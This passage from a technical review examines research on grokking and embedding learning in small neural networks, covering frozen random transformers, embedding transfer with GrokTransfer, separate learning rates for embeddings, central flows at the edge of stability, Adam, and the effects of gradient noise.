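*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) froze the inner layers of two-layer transformers at their random starting values and trained only the token embeddings, the positional embeddings (which encode a token's place in the sequence) and the output layer. Treating the inner layers as fixed is therefore exact for these networks.

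The four tasks were adding modulo 199, reading up to 30 markers, each followed by a value, and returning the value that followed a given marker, adding two 10-digit numbers, and deciding whether a sequence of up to 60 parentheses is balanced. The table gives the median test accuracy over ten random starts for networks of width 1,024.

| Task | Input embeddings and output layer trained | Only input embeddings trained | Only output layer trained |
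|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Finding a marked value | 100% | 100% | 17.7% |
| Adding 10-digit numbers | 100% | 100% | 27.3% |
| Balancing parentheses | 100% | 100% | 92.3% |

With the inner layers frozen, the embeddings trained on modular addition formed circles, so circles do not require the inner layers to adapt. But when Zhong and Andreas also froze the output layer, the network fitted only 68.3% of its training pairs and did little better than guessing on held-out pairs. Training only the input embeddings therefore fails on the task that most theories of embeddings try to explain. A likely reason is that the circular solution compares the angle of $a+b$ with an angle for each possible answer, and random output weights do not place the answers on a circle. The result favours theories, such as Musat's, in which at least the output layer adapts.

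The random layers also have to be wide. At width 16, the partly frozen network scored 1.3% on modular addition, while a fully trained one scored 97.2%. Zhong and Andreas's explanation, which they call "subspace selection", is that a wide random network computes many different functions, and training the embeddings confines its activity to a few dimensions where it happens to compute a useful one. On modular addition, ten directions accounted for 72.9% of the variation in the partly frozen networks' embeddings, compared with 42.0% in fully trained networks. They also trained the embeddings of random transformers to imitate other small random transformers, and the error rose sharply as the width of the imitated network increased from 12 to 32.

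Partly frozen networks did badly on tasks that require storing many unrelated facts. Zhong and Andreas assigned a random value to each pair of integers from 1 to 512 and trained transformers of width 128 to memorise the table. Fully trained networks recalled 80.5% of the entries, and partly frozen ones recalled 4.5%. The partly frozen networks had fewer trainable parameters, which explains part of the gap, but they also stored less per trainable parameter (0.41 bits against 2.88). On simple children's stories, a partly frozen transformer of width 512 reached a loss of 2.64, about the same as a fully trained one of width 32, while the best fully trained networks reached 1.35. The partly frozen network wrote mostly grammatical sentences that made little sense.

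The poor memorisation matters for grokking because a frozen decoder has much less capacity to memorise its examples, so its embeddings may face different forces from the start. Zhong and Andreas leave open whether full training gradually develops the mechanisms they found or takes a different route. The success of the partly frozen networks is also weaker evidence about embeddings in particular than it first appears, because wide random networks can evidently do a lot if someone controls their input. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt can make even a transformer with random embeddings compute a kernel estimator, which predicts by averaging known examples, weighted by their similarity to the new one.

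### Embeddings from another network

If grokking is delayed because the embeddings learn slowly, a network that starts with good embeddings should generalise promptly. Xu, Ni and colleagues tested this in *Let Me Grok for You* (2025) on addition modulo 113, training on 25% of the addition table. They gave a three-layer network one of four fixed codes for the numbers and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and starting scale separately for each code.

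| Code | Information about the numbers | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot (a separate input unit for each number) | None | Delayed, then sudden |
| Pretrained (an OpenAI text-embedding model) | General knowledge from text | Delayed, then sudden |
| Binary digits | Numerical order | Gradual, during training |
| Fourier (positions on seven circles) | The structure of the task | Complete when the network fits its training data |

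With one-hot inputs, the first weight matrix acts as an embedding table that the network must learn, as in Musat's network. The Fourier code supplies the circles and removes the delay, so for this task the rest of the network can learn quickly once it has suitable vectors. But the code has to suit the operation, since encoding the inputs as binary digits did not remove the sudden transition on modular multiplication.

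Usually nobody knows the right code in advance. The group's method, GrokTransfer, gets one by training a small network until it begins to generalise. If $A$ is the small network's embedding table, the large network starts with the embeddings $AB$, where $B$ is a random matrix that converts the short vectors in $A$ to the length the large network needs. Training then updates $A$, $B$ and the rest of the large network.

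One experiment trained a small feedforward network on modular addition to only 30% test accuracy, then used its embeddings to initialise an eight-layer transformer, which generalised with little delay. Training both networks took 74 seconds of computation, compared with 393 seconds for the transformer alone. With transferred embeddings, a two-layer transformer reached 95% test accuracy 46 epochs after it reached 95% training accuracy. With GrokFast, an earlier method that amplifies slowly varying parts of the gradient, the gap was 1,119 epochs.

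The embeddings evidently contain something that even a decoder with a different architecture can use. This is good evidence for treating the arrangement of the vectors as a meaningful state of its own. It is weaker evidence that the embeddings learn independently, because they learned this arrangement together with the small network's decoder. The small network also has to go through its own slow phase of learning, although this takes less compute than in the large network. When Xu and colleagues took the embeddings before the small network had begun to generalise, the large network did not generalise well either.

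*Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) mentions preliminary trials in which transferring layers of a feedforward network other than the embeddings seemed to help in a similar way. If this holds up, GrokTransfer's success would not show that the embeddings in particular cause the delay.

### One step of training on XOR

Xu and colleagues prove that a transferred embedding can remove the delay between fitting the training data and generalising on a simple classification task. Each input has $p$ entries, of which the first two are $1$ or $-1$ and the rest are noise of size $\varepsilon$. The label is the product of the first two entries, so the task is XOR with irrelevant inputs added. With $p=80{,}000$, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and 400 training examples, the noise in each input has length 14.1 and the signal has length 1.4. A wide two-layer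 network fitted the training examples by the fifth epoch but began to generalise only around the 80th.

A network with just three hidden neurons cannot get more than 75% of the answers right, because XOR has four cases and needs a neuron for each. When trained, it reached about 75%, and its neurons responded to three of the four cases. Using their weights as an embedding turns each input into three numbers. Apart from noise, the four cases become

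$$(1,1)\to(0,0,-2),\quad(-1,-1)\to(0,0,2),\quad(-1,1)\to(2,-2,0),\quad(1,-1)\to(-2,2,0).$$

These points are at least 3.5 apart. The noise moves an input away from its point by a distance of order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{p/n}\,\log n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. With the values above, this distance is about 0.2, so the four groups are easy to tell apart even though the small network could not classify them all.

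The theorem states that after one step of gradient descent, a wide network using this embedding will, with high probability, classify every training example correctly and have a test error of at most $e^{-\Omega(\log^2 n)}$, which falls faster than any inverse power of $n$. The proof assumes that the embedding contains little noise, which Xu and colleagues observed in their experiments but did not derive from the small network's training. It also keeps the embedding fixed and trains the next layer. The theorem therefore shows how fast the decoder can learn from a good embedding, but it does not explain how that embedding arises, as an effective theory of embeddings must.

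### Networks without an embedding layer

AlquBoj and colleagues compared feedforward networks with and without an embedding layer on arithmetic modulo 97. The network without embeddings received the two numbers as plain numerical inputs. Its training and validation accuracy rose together on addition, but it never generalised on multiplication. With 128-dimensional embeddings, the network learned both operations and showed the delayed generalisation typical of grokking.

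The group concludes that embeddings are central to the delay, but the network's lack of information about the numbers explains it better than the presence of the layer does. Removing the layer also gave the network the size and order of the numbers, which it otherwise has to discover. Xu and colleagues' network with one-hot inputs had no separate embedding layer and still grokked.

One proposed cause of slow embedding learning is that a training batch may not contain every number. Weight decay shrinks every embedding at each step, but only the numbers in the batch receive a gradient from the examples. For random pairs modulo 97, a given number is missing from about 27% of batches of 64, 7% of batches of 128, and almost no batches of 512. In the experiments, spreading the numbers evenly over the training set sped up generalisation, and the benefit faded at batch sizes of about 512, which is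 consistent with these figures. Training sets in which some numbers were rare led to poor generalisation, but they also contained different entries of the addition table, so the number of updates may not be the only reason.

The equation given for this effect is less convincing. If number $i$ appears in a batch with probability $p_i$ and its gradient stays at a constant $\mathbf g$, its embedding obeys

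$$\frac{d\mathbf E_i}{dt}=-\lambda\mathbf E_i-p_i\mathbf g,\qquad \mathbf E_i(t)=-\frac{p_i\mathbf g}{\lambda}+\left(\mathbf E_i(0)+\frac{p_i\mathbf g}{\lambda}\right)e^{-\lambda t}.$$

A rare number ends up with a smaller embedding, but every embedding approaches its final value at the same rate $\lambda$. Explaining why the network learns rare numbers late would require following how the gradient changes.

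### A separate learning rate for the embeddings

AlquBoj and colleagues also blame the multiplication of the embeddings $\mathbf E$ by the first-layer weights $W$. As in the two-number network, the gradient of each factor contains the other. They measure the size of a matrix by its largest singular value $\sigma_{\max}$, the most it can stretch a vector, and let $f_E$ and $f_W$ be the frequencies with which the two groups receive updates. With learning rates $\eta_E$ and $\eta_W$, the sizes of the updates then satisfy

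$$\frac{\|\Delta\mathbf E\|}{\|\Delta W\|}\propto\frac{\eta_E\,\sigma_{\max}(W)\,f_E}{\eta_W\,\sigma_{\max}(\mathbf E)\,f_W}.$$

Setting this ratio to a constant gives their rule for the learning rates:

$$c=\frac{\eta_E}{\eta_W}\propto\frac{\sigma_{\max}(\mathbf E)}{\sigma_{\max}(W)}\cdot\frac{f_W}{f_E}.$$

As an invented example, suppose $\sigma_{\max}(\mathbf E)=12$, $\sigma_{\max}(W)=2$ and the constant of proportionality is 1. With a batch size of 64, every batch updates $W$, but only about 73% of batches update a given embedding. The rule gives $c=6/0.73\approx8.2$, so the embeddings should learn about eight times as fast as the first layer. With a batch size of 512, nearly every number appears in each batch, and $c$ falls to about 6.

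In the experiments, the group set $c=10$. Smaller values trained the embeddings too slowly, and larger ones made training unstable. With $c=10$, networks generalised sooner on all four arithmetic datasets than with a single learning rate. The paper shows the improvement as accuracy curves and gives no speed-up factor.

The improvement is evidence that the speed of the embeddings matters, but it barely tests the formula. All these networks used Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. A difference in gradient size between $\mathbf E$ and $W$ therefore mostly cancels in the updates, and setting $c=10$ makes the embeddings take larger steps instead of equalising the two. Numbers missing from batches can't explain the improvement either, because the comparison used batches of 512.

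The phase diagrams for simpler models also showed that faster embeddings can help. This is a problem for variable projection, which assumes that the decoder learns faster than the embeddings. A network with $c=10$ may generalise quickly partly because its decoder does not adapt fully to poor embeddings. AlquBoj and colleagues also found that the rank of $W$, the number of independent directions it uses, fell a second time when the network generalised, while the rank of the embeddings hardly changed. So one of the clearest changes at generalisation occurred in the layer after the embeddings, even though the network was meant to show the importance of embeddings.

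### Finite steps

Adam is one of several differences between these experiments and gradient flow, from which most reduced models start. The finite size of the steps is another, and its effect on the two-number network can be calculated exactly. Without weight decay, one step changes $a$ to $a+\eta br$ and $b$ to $b+\eta ar$, where $r=1-ab$ is the shortfall. Squaring and subtracting gives

$$a_{\text{new}}^2-b_{\text{new}}^2=(a^2-b^2)(1-\eta^2r^2).$$

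The difference $a^2-b^2$, which gradient flow conserves, therefore shrinks slightly whenever the product differs from its target. Starting from $a=0.1$ and $b=1$ with $\eta=0.01$, it shrinks by well under 1% in total, so the flow is a very good approximation.

Larger steps change the outcome. Near the target, each step multiplies the error by $1-\eta(a^2+b^2)$, so the error grows if $a^2+b^2$ exceeds $2/\eta$. With $\eta=0.5$ the limit is 4, so the solution $a=0.5$, $b=2$, where $a^2+b^2=4.25$, is unstable. Gradient flow would leave the two numbers there, but with these larger steps any small disturbance makes their product oscillate around 1 until they are more equal and $a$ is at least 0.52.

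Something similar happens in real networks. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, study the sharpness $S$, which is the curvature of the loss in its most steeply curved direction. It tends to rise during training. In one run with $\eta=0.01$, it reached the limit $2/\eta=200$ after about 2,900 steps. The weights then began to oscillate, but training did not diverge, because oscillation lowers the sharpness. To see why, displace the weights by a distance $x$ along the sharpest direction $\mathbf u$ and expand the gradient:

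$$\nabla L(\theta+x\mathbf u)\approx\nabla L(\theta)+xS\,\mathbf u+\tfrac12x^2\,\nabla S(\theta).$$

The middle term changes sign with $x$ and averages out. The last one does not, so gradient descent also moves towards lower sharpness. The average path follows what the group calls a central flow. When only one direction oscillates,

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\eta\left[\nabla L+\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S\right],\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{2\,\langle\nabla S,-\nabla L\rangle}{\|\nabla S\|^2}.$$

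The requirement that the sharpness stay exactly at its limit determines $\sigma^2$, the average of $x^2$, without any fitting. A central flow is therefore also an effective theory, but it keeps every layer and eliminates the oscillations.

Cohen and colleagues tested the approach on six architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers. It accurately predicted the average path of the weights and the smoothed loss curve, though it did worse with very large learning rates and somewhat worse with cross-entropy than with squared error. The tests were limited to small networks and datasets, and every training step used the full training set. They still set a much higher standard than most theories of embeddings meet, since those theories usually match real networks only in the shape of a curve or the final arrangement of the embeddings.

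The extra term complicates a theory of embeddings. The sharpness generally depends on all the layers, so its gradient pushes the embeddings according to the curvature of the whole network. This push would remain even if the decoder were at its best response.

How the theory models the oscillations can also matter. The central flow holds the sharpness at its limit from the moment it arrives there. *Edge Flow* (2026) instead gives the size of the oscillations its own differential equation. The size of the oscillations lags behind the sharpness, so the sharpness first overshoots the limit and then settles, as in real gradient descent. Both flows tracked the main measurements of training on a convolutional network.

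### Adam and its memory

Adam's scaling changes which solution a network reaches. In its extreme form, Adam moves every parameter by the same amount at each step, using only the sign of the gradient to choose the direction. In the two-number network with positive $a$ and $b$, this conserves $a-b$ instead of $a^2-b^2$. From $a=0.1$ and $b=1$, gradient flow ends at $a=0.79$, while the sign rule ends at $a=0.65$. The quantities that determine the outcome in the pair models of Baek and colleagues and of van Rossem and Saxe are therefore not conserved in networks trained with Adam.

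Adam's running averages of recent gradients and their squares also add variables that a reduced model has to keep or eliminate. Cohen and colleagues study this for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. Each parameter has a running average $\nu$ of its squared gradient, and its step size is $\eta/\sqrt\nu$. Their central flow follows both the weights and $\nu$. They then assume that $\nu$ adapts infinitely fast, replace it with the value it would settle to at the current weights, and obtain an equation for the weights alone.

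This is the same kind of argument as timescale separation for a decoder, and here it was checked directly. Some time after the oscillations began, the measured $\nu$ came close to its resting value and then followed that value as the weights changed. The simpler equation predicted training tolerably well over moderate periods, but less accurately than the version that kept $\nu$. The resting value depends on the curvature of the whole loss, so the step size for an embedding still depends on the decoder.

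### Gradient noise

Most training uses small random batches, so each step follows a noisy estimate of the gradient. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, combine the effects of noise and finite steps in a modified loss. If $\mathbf g$ is the gradient for a random batch, gradient flow on

$$F(\theta)=L(\theta)+\lambda\|\theta\|^2+\frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb E\|\mathbf g\|^2$$

approximates the average effect of the real steps to first order in $\eta$. The last term favours weights for which the batch gradients are small. By analogy with physics, they call its pull an entropic force.

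This force links layers that could otherwise keep different scales. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the weights $W_i$ of one layer by $e^s$ and those of another, $W_j$, by $e^{-s}$ leaves the outputs unchanged. The gradients scale the opposite way, so $\|\mathbf g_i\|^2$ changes by a factor of $e^{-2s}$ and $\|\mathbf g_j\|^2$ by $e^{2s}$. At a minimum of $F$, the derivative with respect to $s$ has to be zero, which gives

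$$\eta\left(\mathbb E\|\mathbf g_i\|^2-\mathbb E\|\mathbf g_j\|^2\right)=4\lambda\left(\|W_i\|^2-\|W_j\|^2\right).$$

Without weight decay, the layers end up with equally large gradients on average. With very small steps, weight decay makes their weights equally large instead. The gradients did become balanced in experiments where a ReLU network learned to imitate another network on images of digits. An embedding table and the layer that multiplies it can be rescaled in the same way, so noise and weight decay jointly set the size of the embeddings relative to the next layer.

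Ziyin and colleagues conclude that theories based on conservation laws are questionable outside the limit of infinitely small steps. This seems too strong for short runs. The identity for $a^2-b^2$ also holds when the target varies randomly from step to step. If the resulting error has a typical size of 0.1 and $\eta=0.01$, $a^2-b^2$ takes about a million steps to shrink by a factor of $e$. With $\eta=0.1$ it takes about 10,000 steps, and many grokking experiments run for much longer than that.

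However, modular addition has no random errors in its targets. Once a network fits every training example, all the batch gradients become small, so the noise almost disappears under plain gradient descent. Under squared error, the remaining shortfall is of order $\lambda$, so the noise shrinks $a^2-b^2$ at a rate of about $\eta^2\lambda^2$ per step, far more slowly than weight decay does. Noise should therefore matter least during the slow drift that Musat describes. Adam weakens this argument because it divides by the recent size of the gradients, which can turn even tiny gradients into substantial steps.
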